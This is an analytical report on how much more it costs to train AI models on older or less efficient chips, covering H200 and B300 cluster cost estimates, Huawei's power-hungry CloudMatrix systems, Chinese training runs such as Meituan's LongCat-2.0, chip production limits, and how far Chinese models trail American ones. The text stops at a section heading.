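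A price cut would not immediately produce more chips, though. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that demand was far above supply, according to NDTV Profit's *Momentum Is Real*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025. Lower prices would mostly move money from Nvidia to the customers who got chips. Cloud companies could keep the savings by charging developers the same rent as before.

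Nvidia has less visible ways to compete on price. Patel and colleagues think it prefers investing in its largest customers to cutting prices, which would lower its reported margin and alarm investors. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips this way before it had installed any TPUs. An equivalent price cut on chips with a 75% margin would reduce the effective margin to 64% and the simple break-even to 2.8. Nvidia also supports customers' borrowing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports $105 billion of credit support for an Ohio data centre that will serve OpenAI.

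Nvidia's margin is now falling for another reason. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is absorbing higher component costs on existing orders and expects this to reduce its gross margin to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. It plans to set new prices for the following financial year and expects the margin to recover to 72–73%. Kress avoided a direct answer when asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to compete with customers' own chips.

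Rising memory prices weaken the case for in-house chips. If memory doubled in price, a B200 would cost about 57% more to make, but Nvidia could keep its price at $35,000 and let its margin fall from 82% to 71%. A company that buys chips near cost would have to pay the increase itself unless its suppliers had agreed to fixed prices.

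## Cluster cost estimates: adding networking and electricity

A slower chip can cost less per operation than a faster one and still be more expensive to use, because the same computation needs more servers, networking and power. Including these costs, IFP estimated in December 2025 that a training cluster of H200s costs about 1.5 times as much as an equally fast cluster of B300s. Both chips use the same class of process node, so the estimate measures the cost of being one chip generation behind, rather than one process generation. The same method gives ratios from 1.2 to 2.1 depending on how one prices the servers, and more than 4 if developers can train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic.

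IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a cluster of B30As, the half-sized Blackwell chips that Nvidia planned to sell in China, would have cost 24% more than a B300 cluster of the same speed. The chips alone would have cost 15% less, because a B30A had half the speed of a B300 at a reported price of $22,500, against $53,000. But the rest of a server doesn't get cheaper when its chips do, so the servers would have cost about 10% more. The cluster would also have needed about twice as much networking, because it had twice as many chips.

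### H200 clusters against B300 clusters

IFP starts with a B300 cluster and assumes that servers account for 71% of its cost, networking between servers for 19% and energy for 10%. These shares come from Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that developers used to train frontier models, with the purchase cost spread over the equipment's life. Each part then grows with the number of older servers needed:

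cost penalty = 0.71 × n × (r / r₀) + 0.19 × n + 0.10 × n × (w / w₀)

Here n is the number of older servers that match one B300 server in peak speed, r is the hourly rent of an older server, and w is its maximum power draw. For a B300 server, the hourly rent is r₀ and the maximum power draw is w₀.

A B300 server with eight chips performs 36 petaFLOPS in FP8, rents for $41.24 an hour and draws up to 15.1 kilowatts. An H200 server performs 16 petaFLOPS, rents for $22.58 and draws 10.2 kilowatts. The developer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match each B300 server, each at 55% of the rent and 68% of the power. As multiples of the B300 cluster's total cost, the H200 cluster costs 0.87 for servers, 0.43 for networking and 0.15 for energy, or 1.45 in total, which IFP rounds to 1.5. Networking accounts for more than half of the extra cost, although it is less than a fifth of the B300 cluster's cost.

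IFP also lists prices and speeds for B200, A100 and V100 servers. The table shows the formula's results for all of them, with the cost of the B300 cluster set to 1.

| Cluster and number format | Servers per B300 server | Server cost | Networking cost | Energy cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, 8-bit | 1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B200, 8-bit | 1 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| H200, 8-bit | 2.25 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
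| A100, 16-bit | 7.2 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.31 | 3.0 |
| V100, 16-bit | 36 | 2.33 | 6.84 | 0.83 | 10.0 |

Older servers are much cheaper to rent, which offsets most of the cost of needing more of them. A V100 cluster needs 36 times as many servers as a B300 cluster, but renting them all costs only 3.3 times as much. The formula uses the same networking cost per server for both clusters, so networking costs rise 36-fold and make up about two-thirds of the V100 cluster's total cost.

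The A100 figure of 3.0 is too low. IFP lists an A100 server at 5 petaFLOPS, its "sparse" speed, but uses dense speeds for the other servers. The server's eight A100s each perform 312 trillion dense operations per second, for a total of 2.5 petaFLOPS. With that correction, the developer needs 14.4 A100 servers to match each B300 server, and the penalty doubles to about 6.

About half of the corrected penalty for the A100 and V100 comes from the number format, because they use 16-bit arithmetic and the B300 uses 8-bit. If every developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic and the B300 runs at half its 8-bit speed, the penalty is about 3 for the A100 and 5 for the V100. The H200's penalty stays at 1.45 because its speed also halves.

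IFP assumes that networking costs the same per chip whatever the chip's speed. This is doubtful for the oldest servers, because a slow chip produces results more slowly and could use slower, cheaper links. If networking cost depended only on the cluster's total speed, the penalty would fall to 1.2 for the H200 and from 10 to 3.4 for the V100. But a network with many more chips may need an extra layer of switches, which the simple formula leaves out. The H200 estimate is therefore more reliable than the V100 estimate, which depends most on the networking assumption.

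Nvidia has also claimed that Blackwell is 30 times as fast as the H200. The figure is for running a large model for many users, where chips have to exchange data very quickly, and it compares single chips regardless of price. IFP divides it by 2 because developers rarely used Blackwell's full 4-bit speed, by 3.5 because Nvidia assumed a poorly connected H200 cluster, and by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper. That leaves Blackwell with an advantage of about 1.7 times. The 3.5 correction is the most speculative, since it relies on a way of connecting H200s that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Without that correction, IFP's industry contacts put the H200's disadvantage at 2.5 to 5 times for typical large models. Most training runs don't depend on such fast links between many chips.

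### Renting and buying give different answers

The weakest part of the calculation is its use of rental prices instead of purchase prices. The rent on an older server falls as newer ones become available, even though its first owner paid the full price. Cloud rents normally cover power, buildings and some networking, so the formula probably counts part of those costs twice.

Developers who rent chips don't need the formula, because they can divide the rental price by the chip's speed. By that measure, the H200 costs only 1.23 times as much per operation as the B300.

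IFP cites purchase prices of $400,000–500,000 for an H200 server in May 2025 and estimates about $530,000 for a B300 server. Putting those prices into the formula raises the penalty for using H200s to between 1.8 and 2.1. IFP had no price for a whole B300 server, so it extrapolated by multiplying the price of one chip by ten, which is roughly the ratio of server price to chip price for the H200.

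ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses prices that imply a much larger gap. It assumes $450,000 for an H200 server and $2.6 million for a rack of 72 GB200s, so the H200s cost about four times as much per 16-bit operation. Including the rest of the equipment, that is $56,000 per H200 and $36,000 per GB200, which is below SemiAnalysis's estimate of $44,000–49,000 for a GB200 in a rack. ChinaTalk notes that the largest cloud companies probably assemble their own H200 servers instead of buying Nvidia's, so its H200 price is probably too high for them.

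A penalty of about 1.2x for renters and up to about 2x for buyers therefore seems reasonable. IFP's figure of 1.5x lies between the two and equals about a year of progress in price-performance at the trend rate of 49% a year.

IFP's cost shares omit buildings, but including them doesn't change the estimate much. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If server costs rose by a factor of 1.23, IFP's rental ratio, and all other costs rose in line with power use, as building and cooling costs roughly do, the H200's penalty would be 1.35. If the other costs instead rose with the number of chips, as networking costs do in IFP's formula, the penalty would be 1.64. The actual penalty should fall between these figures.

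The choice of Blackwell chip makes a difference of similar size. A B200 server has the same 8-bit speed as a B300 server but rents for $35.40. The H200 cluster costs 1.6 times as much as a B200 cluster.

### If developers train in 4-bit arithmetic

The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while the H200 does not support 4-bit arithmetic. A developer who could train entirely in FP4 would need a third as many B300s as in FP8, so the H200's penalty would rise from 1.45 to about 4.4. IFP estimates that the H200 cluster's price-performance is about 20% of the B300 cluster's in this case, compared with 70% in FP8.

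When IFP published its estimate, 8-bit training was still spreading and most models used 16-bit arithmetic. Past format changes took three to four years to become widespread. Research from a year earlier had suggested that 7 or 8 bits were the best compromise between speed and accuracy.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows that 4-bit training can work for a large model. The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, or piece of text. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. To see how this affected accuracy, the developers continued training copies of the model from three points in the run in 16-bit arithmetic. The training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed from that of the 4-bit run by less than 0.4% on average.

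NVIDIA knew of no larger run that had trained stably and accurately in this format. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The $1 billion cluster from the opening example could perform about 50 times as many in 100 days. So developers used 4-bit training for a large model in 2026, but the run was much smaller than a frontier developer could afford. Leading AI companies disclose little about their number formats, and some may have done larger 4-bit runs.

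Even NVIDIA did not use 4-bit arithmetic throughout. It kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers at higher precision, along with several other components, including those that relate different parts of a text to each other. Using FP4 for only some operations greatly reduces the benefit. If half the operations run in FP4 and the rest in FP8, the B300 finishes 1.5 times as fast as in FP8 alone, and the H200's penalty is 2.2. With 80% in FP4, the penalty is about 3.1.

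More developers now have hardware that could use the format. In late 2025, Google and Anthropic relied on chips that did not support 4-bit training, according to IFP. Anthropic has since begun using Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site contains Nvidia B200s and B300s.

### How IFP used the estimate

IFP opposes selling H200s to China, and a small cost penalty for using older chips strengthens its argument. If the older chips cost only 50% more to use, Chinese developers could build clusters that run as fast as American ones, and the Chinese government could pay part of the difference. IFP estimates that without US exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing capacity made in 2026 as China would, and that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

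IFP's use of rental prices and 8-bit arithmetic makes the H200 look better. The choice of 8-bit arithmetic was well supported in December 2025, and IFP also reports the 4-bit result. The choice of rental prices has less support, because IFP's report on the B30A gives purchase prices that imply a penalty of about 2. Much of the policy argument would still hold with a penalty of 2, since the H200 was far faster than any chip Chinese companies could make in quantity.

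Soon after IFP published its report, the US government decided to allow H200 exports, but the Chinese government told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market, according to Tom's Hardware. Most Chinese developers therefore did not have the option of paying the 50% premium for use in China.

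### What inefficient chips add to the electricity bill

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the usual example of an inefficient system built with older chips. It combines 384 Ascend 910C chips, made on a 7nm-class process, across 16 racks. It performs about 300 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 559 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips, performs 180 petaFLOPS and draws 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system therefore uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, give a ratio of 2.5, using a slightly higher estimate of Huawei's power use.

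The older process explains only part of this. A 7nm circuit uses about 1.4 times as much power as a 5nm circuit of the same performance, and the remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from chip design, memory and networking. Huawei needs so many chips that copper cables can't connect them all, so it links them with 6,912 optical transceivers, devices that convert electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never produced it, because the transceivers used too much power and made the system too expensive and unreliable.

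The next table gives the annual electricity cost of one CloudMatrix 384 and of the about 1.7 GB200 racks needed to match its 16-bit speed. The costs are for running both at full power all year, excluding cooling. The two national average prices come from ChinaTalk. The prices for Beijing and Ulanqab, a data centre hub in Inner Mongolia, come from Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

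| Location | Price per kilowatt-hour | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 racks of equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 5.3 cents | $261,000 | $113,000 |
| China, industrial average | 6 cents | $294,000 | $127,000 |
| United States, industrial average | 9 cents | $441,000 | $191,000 |
| Beijing | 11.9 cents | $584,000 | $252,000 |

At average electricity prices, a Chinese developer would pay $294,000 a year to power Huawei's system, while an American developer would pay $191,000 to power Nvidia's, a difference of about $100,000 a year or $400,000 over four years. ChinaTalk puts the price of Huawei's system, the CloudMatrix 384, at about $8 million. The matching GB200 racks from Nvidia would cost $4.3 million at ChinaTalk's price, or $5.3–5.9 million at the SemiAnalysis estimate. Huawei's hardware costs $2–4 million more, which is at least five times the extra spending on electricity over four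 years.

Cheap Chinese power reduces the disadvantage but usually doesn't remove it. Electricity would have to cost 57% less in China than in the United States to offset a 2.3-fold difference in efficiency. Bank of America analysts put the average difference for industrial users at 30%, according to The Daily Star. Even Ulanqab's price is only about 40% below ChinaTalk's US average.

Subsidies can close the rest of the gap for some sites. Trivium China (2025) cites a Financial Times report that subsidies had cut energy bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres, after technology companies complained about the cost of running domestic chips. At half the Chinese average price, a CloudMatrix 384 would cost about $147,000 a year to power, less than it would cost to power the equivalent GB200 racks in the United States.

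Such subsidies save little compared with the total cost of a cluster. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt American data centre, the whole site costs $8.5 billion a year. The model's assumptions about electricity prices, cooling and utilisation imply a power bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Using 2.3 times as much power would raise the total by about 9% at the same electricity price, or by about 4% if electricity were one-third cheaper.

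### When the power supply limits the cluster

Efficiency matters much more when a site can't get more electricity at any reasonable price, because the developer can't power the extra chips needed to make up for slower ones. The cluster's size then depends on the available power divided by the power needed per operation.

ChinaTalk considers a 400-megawatt data centre with 312 megawatts left for AI systems after cooling, ordinary processors and storage. That would power 2,154 Nvidia GB200 racks or 520 Huawei CloudMatrix systems. At peak 16-bit speed, the Nvidia site would reach about 388,000 petaFLOPS and the Huawei site 156,000, or 40% as much. ChinaTalk's own figure for Huawei is higher, at 52%, because ChinaTalk assumes that memory speed limits training more than arithmetic speed does.

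Epoch AI's estimates for two operating sites show a similar gap. *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 1,175 per megawatt, 2.5 times as many. At Colossus 2's efficiency, Horinger's 170 megawatts could power 200,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates don't independently confirm the CloudMatrix figures, because Epoch AI partly relies on chip efficiency to estimate what Horinger contains.

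The comparison also understates Huawei's disadvantage for developers who train in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, but the 910C reaches that speed only with integers. For these developers, the gap per megawatt would be about fivefold.

Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips, but that its developers rarely face a hard limit on power. Since 2011, the country has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. Világgazdaság reports that developers have committed to building about 15 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Ulanqab alone. Because power is plentiful and chips are scarce, it makes sense for Huawei to accept high power use if that lets it connect more chips.

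American developers are more likely to run out of power. Some have turned to on-site gas turbines because the grid can't supply enough, but estimated delivery dates for new ones now extend to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if past growth continues, and they expect power to be the main constraint on that growth.

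A developer in that position can lose much of a site's potential computing capacity by keeping older Nvidia chips, even if they are already paid for. IFP's server figures imply that a site full of H200s does about two-thirds as much 8-bit arithmetic as the same site full of B300s, and that a site full of A100s does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as one full of B300s. The owner may therefore do better by replacing working chips than by waiting years for a larger power connection.

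Efficiency also improves more slowly than price-performance, so an efficiency gap takes longer to close. Pilz and colleagues find that computing per watt in leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the 2.3- to 2.5-fold gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's systems equals about three years of progress. A developer could get around one site's power limit by spreading a training run across several sites, which Pilz and colleagues expect to become more common as clusters outgrow local power supplies.

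## Training runs: what developers achieved on older or weaker chips

The cluster estimates assume that older chips run as reliably as new ones and reach the same fraction of their peak speed. Actual training runs could test this, but developers rarely publish enough detail. The Chinese delivery company Meituan made the most ambitious claim in June 2026, when it announced LongCat-2.0, a language model that it said it had trained entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. By an outside estimate, the training took about 10²⁵ operations. That is three times as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024, but 2% of what Epoch AI tentatively estimates for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. Chinese developers can apparently train large models on older chips, though Meituan hasn't shown how efficiently it did so.

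The table lists the main Chinese runs. All four produced mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so they need much less training compute than models of the same size that use all their parameters.

| Model | Chips | Number of chips | Training compute (operations) | Utilisation | Published cost | Evidence for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
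| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 34% (calculated) | $5.6 million | Technical report |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | Huawei Ascend | about 6,000 | – | 30% | – | Technical report |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | not established | – | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (calculated) | – | – | Press reports and a leaked transcript |
| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | unnamed Chinese chip | over 50,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ (estimated) | 30% (assumed) | – | Company statement |

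### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower links to other chips, but it is made with the same process and has the same peak speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore not evidence about older processes, though people often cite it as proof that a developer can manage without the best chips.

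DeepSeek's technical report, quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), puts the full training at 2.788 million H800 hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final run. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model.

Epoch AI's compute estimate is 34% of what the chips could have done in those hours at their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, where the H800 is twice as fast, and the estimate is only 17% of the 8-bit peak.

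### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei has published the most useful figures for its Ascend chips, although it has an interest in making the chips look good. It reported 30% utilisation when training Pangu Ultra MoE, about the same as the figure usually assumed for Nvidia hardware.

However, Huawei designed the model to suit its Ascend chips. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), its engineers simulated several designs and chose one that matched the chips' strengths. Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to the speed of their memory and links, so models with wider layers kept them busier. A developer who wanted a different design might get lower utilisation.

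Huawei's engineers also had to put a lot of work into software. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes changes that raised utilisation on a smaller model by 35%, partly by letting chips exchange data while they computed. Without those changes, the same training on the same chips would have cost a customer 1.35 times as much.

Utilisation can be low on Nvidia's chips too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a model trained on B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. But 21% of a B300's 16-bit peak is about 470 trillion useful operations per second, while 30% of an Ascend 910C's is about 230 trillion. The B300 is about three times as fast at peak speed, but only about twice as fast in this comparison. These figures come from different models on different clusters, so they can't establish a general ratio.

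### Meituan's 50,000 chips

Meituan described LongCat-2.0 as the first trillion-parameter model to complete both training and inference on a domestic cluster of this size, according to The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. Meituan did not name the chipmaker, The Decoder noted.

Analysts disagree about which chip Meituan used. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer something like Huawei's Ascend 910B, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 GB. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, reports that others infer the newer 910C from the network's speed and a figure of 64 GB of memory per die. The 910C has two dies with 64 GB each, so both groups could be partly right if Meituan counted each die as a chip. The cluster would then contain about 25,000 910Cs, with the same total speed as 50,000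 910Bs.

The model has about 48 billion active parameters, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. If 50,000 910Bs ran at 30% utilisation without interruption, they would finish in about 20 days. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate 33 days, because they assume that failures, restarts and communication delays take up much of the time. Their range for productive time, 40–75%, gives a run of 27 to 51 days. The estimated cost of the run therefore varies by almost a factor of two depending on reliability alone, about as much as a full process node might change it.

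Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find Meituan's account plausible and consistent, but nobody outside the company can check it. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, that its software detected random memory errors, and that grouping up to 48 machines with fast links raised training throughput by about 30%. It has not published the run's length, utilisation or failure rate.

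The extra cost of using older chips was probably small for a company of Meituan's size. Running 50,000 chips for an estimated 33 days uses about 1.7 million chip-days. At $16,000 per 910B and a working life of four to five years, the final run's share of the chip cost was about $15–19 million. With H100s at $26,000 each, and the same utilisation and share of lost time, it would have been $9–12 million. Obtaining 50,000 chips and making them work together was probably much harder than paying the difference.

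There is also little sign that the chips made the model worse. Meituan compares LongCat-2.0 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. LongCat-2.0 beats Gemini on some coding tests, but The Decoder reports that it is far behind on some others. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say third-party tests put LongCat-2.0 near Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. LongCat-2.0 used a broadly similar amount of compute, so one would expect similar performance if older chips make training slower and more expensive without making the model worse.

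### DeepSeek and Zhipu on Ascend

Other developers have had more trouble. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek then used Nvidia chips for training and Ascend chips for inference.

DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in April 2026, is harder to judge. Huawei said its newest chips would support the model, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. But "training" includes both pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and post-training, which refines it afterwards. Much of post-training consists of generating answers with many independent copies of the model, so a broken chip stops only one copy, whereas in pre-training it can hold up thousands of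 other chips.

Ascend chips can handle post-training on a model of this size. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how another team updated all the parameters of the V4 models on an Ascend cluster. The best clue about pre-training is a leaked transcript from July 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips.

That many chips could have provided enough computing power to train DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips were from the Ascend 950 series and as productive as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham expect, pre-training would have taken about two months. But DeepSeek may have received the chips after it trained V4, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think it still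 reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

There is even less evidence that Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, trained its large GLM language models on Ascend. In January 2026 the company said it had trained GLM-Image, a much smaller image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed new GLM models because it lost access to advanced chips, and links the delays to new limits on renting chips in other Asian countries. If Zhipu could easily have moved its training to Ascend, losing rented chips should have mattered less.

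### How much of the gap comes from the process

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much useful training computation as an Ascend 950DT. They assume that training Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. By their estimate, a run of that size would take about 49 days on 50,000 of the Ascend chips and about five days on 50,000 GB300s.

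The GB300's 8-bit peak speed is five times the 950DT's, which leaves a factor of about two that comes from weaker software, failures and slow communication. The estimate assumes that the GB300 averages 22% of its peak over the whole run and the 950DT only 11%. This factor of two is the least certain part, because the estimate for the Huawei cluster ranges from 33 to 146 days.

Here too, the older process explains only part of the factor of five. Much of the rest comes from a larger area of silicon and better matrix units, as with the B300's lead in 4-bit speed. Huawei's latest process is probably less than a full node behind the one Nvidia uses for Blackwell, and a full node accounts for a factor of only 1.4 to 1.9. The process therefore accounts for less than a factor of two in a roughly tenfold gap.

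Software and reliability can improve without a new manufacturing process. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilisation 1.5-fold, but it hasn't given the starting levels, so these figures are hard to use.

A different hardware design can also avoid some of the software work. Developers trained *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred language models, on up to 64 machines from the American company Cerebras. Each machine contains one wafer-sized chip made on TSMC's 7nm process. A separate memory unit stores the model and streams it to the chips, so developers don't have to divide the model among thousands of small chips. Jais 2 is far from the frontier, so these runs don't show whether the approach would work for the largest models.

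Small clusters also limit the size of a training run, even when the cost per operation is low. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the same utilisation, a run that takes 100 days at Colossus 2 would take almost four years at Horinger. Even with chips as good as Nvidia's, Horinger would need many more of them to match Colossus 2.

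### Google's and Amazon's chips at the frontier

American companies have trained some of the best models on chips that are each slower than Nvidia's. Google says it trained Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, on its own TPUs. It scored 154 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a month later, scored 152. The margins of error overlap, so the two models were about level.

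Amazon said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips to build and run its Claude models. In 16-bit arithmetic, that cluster has about 18 times the peak speed of Meituan's, if Meituan used 910Bs. Each Trainium2 is only 1.8 times as fast as a 910B, so most of the difference comes from having ten times as many chips.

These are company statements, and neither Google nor Anthropic publishes the training compute or utilisation of its leading models. The runs also don't show how well an older process would do, since both companies used chips made on the same family of processes as Nvidia's Blackwell. But they are strong evidence that developers don't need the fastest available chip to train a leading model.

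### How long a chip stays in frontier use

Developers also keep using a chip for large models after its successor arrives. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that have dropped out of frontier use, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. That median is longer than the two to three years Nvidia takes to bring out a new generation.

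The median for seven earlier designs was only 2.6 years. Chips may now last longer, but the samples are small, and Epoch AI could not identify the hardware for nine models that might change the result. Epoch AI also counts to the date of publication, which is weeks or months after the final training run ended.

This record is better evidence about keeping old chips than about buying them. Performance per dollar improves almost fivefold in 3.9 years at the trend rate of 49% a year. An owner who has already paid for the chips can ignore most of that improvement and compare only running costs, but a new buyer can't. The 3.9-year median suggests that a developer one generation behind can still train a top-ten model. It doesn't show that the developer can match the leader, because a top-ten model may use far less compute than the largest one.

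### How far Chinese models trail

The latest measurements put the best Chinese models about six or seven months behind the best American ones. In July 2026, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model, released in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, tested the same model on cybersecurity tasks and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

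The next table adds other estimates. The first covers the best Chinese model at each point in time, and all the others except the last cover individual models.

| Source and date | Chinese model | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | best at the time | general | 7 on average (4–14) |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | reasoning | 3–6 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | general | about 8 |
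| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | leading models | general | up to 9 (projection) |

DeepSeek's estimate for its own model is lower than CAISI's. DeepSeek used standard public benchmarks, which developers can tune models to do well on. CAISI also uses private tests, including a software test on which GLM-5.2 scored 42% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

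Gaps measured in percentages are even less reliable than gaps measured in months. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model in November 2026 scored 47 points on an index run by Artificial Analysis and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28%.

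### Why the lag is not a measure of chips

If chips alone determined the lag, it would probably be much longer. The B300 does 4.2 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, which equals 3.6 years of progress at the trend rate.

The lag is shorter partly because many of the Chinese models in these comparisons probably made little use of Chinese chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to use Nvidia hardware for their main runs, and Chinese companies have obtained it through legal imports, smuggling and rented data centres abroad. SMIC's process can't explain the lag for models trained on Nvidia hardware.

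Better algorithms also let developers do more with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/120 of its speculative figure for Grok 4. Kimi scored 145 on the capabilities index, compared with 147 for Grok 4, which came out four months earlier. But xAI may have used its compute poorly, because GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated eighth of Grok 4's compute.

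Some of the apparent efficiency may come from **distillation**, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and guesses that it is six months behind overall, but further behind in pre-training, which takes the most compute. If that is right, the overall lag understates what Chinese developers lose by having less compute.

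Tom's Hardware's projection of nine months has the same problem. The US government recently tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other Asian countries, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. If the lag grows over the next year, it will be hard to tell which of these changes caused it, and neither involves the process Chinese factories use to make chips.

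## Production estimates: when supply limits developers more than price

A developer whose chips cost twice as much per operation can match a rival by spending twice as much, provided it can buy the extra chips. Developers in China often can't in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year, with the combined peak performance of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Colossus 2 alone contains the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so a Chinese company would need more than a year of Huawei's entire output to match it with Huawei's chips.

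The B300 delivers roughly two to six times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, depending on the price and number format, but Nvidia's total output is about 25 times as large. Spending more can't close that gap while supply is fixed, because buyers would only bid up the price of the same chips.

DeepSeek's plans show how tight supply is. The company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve its users and does not currently plan to train on them.

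### How a fourfold gap becomes a 25-fold gap

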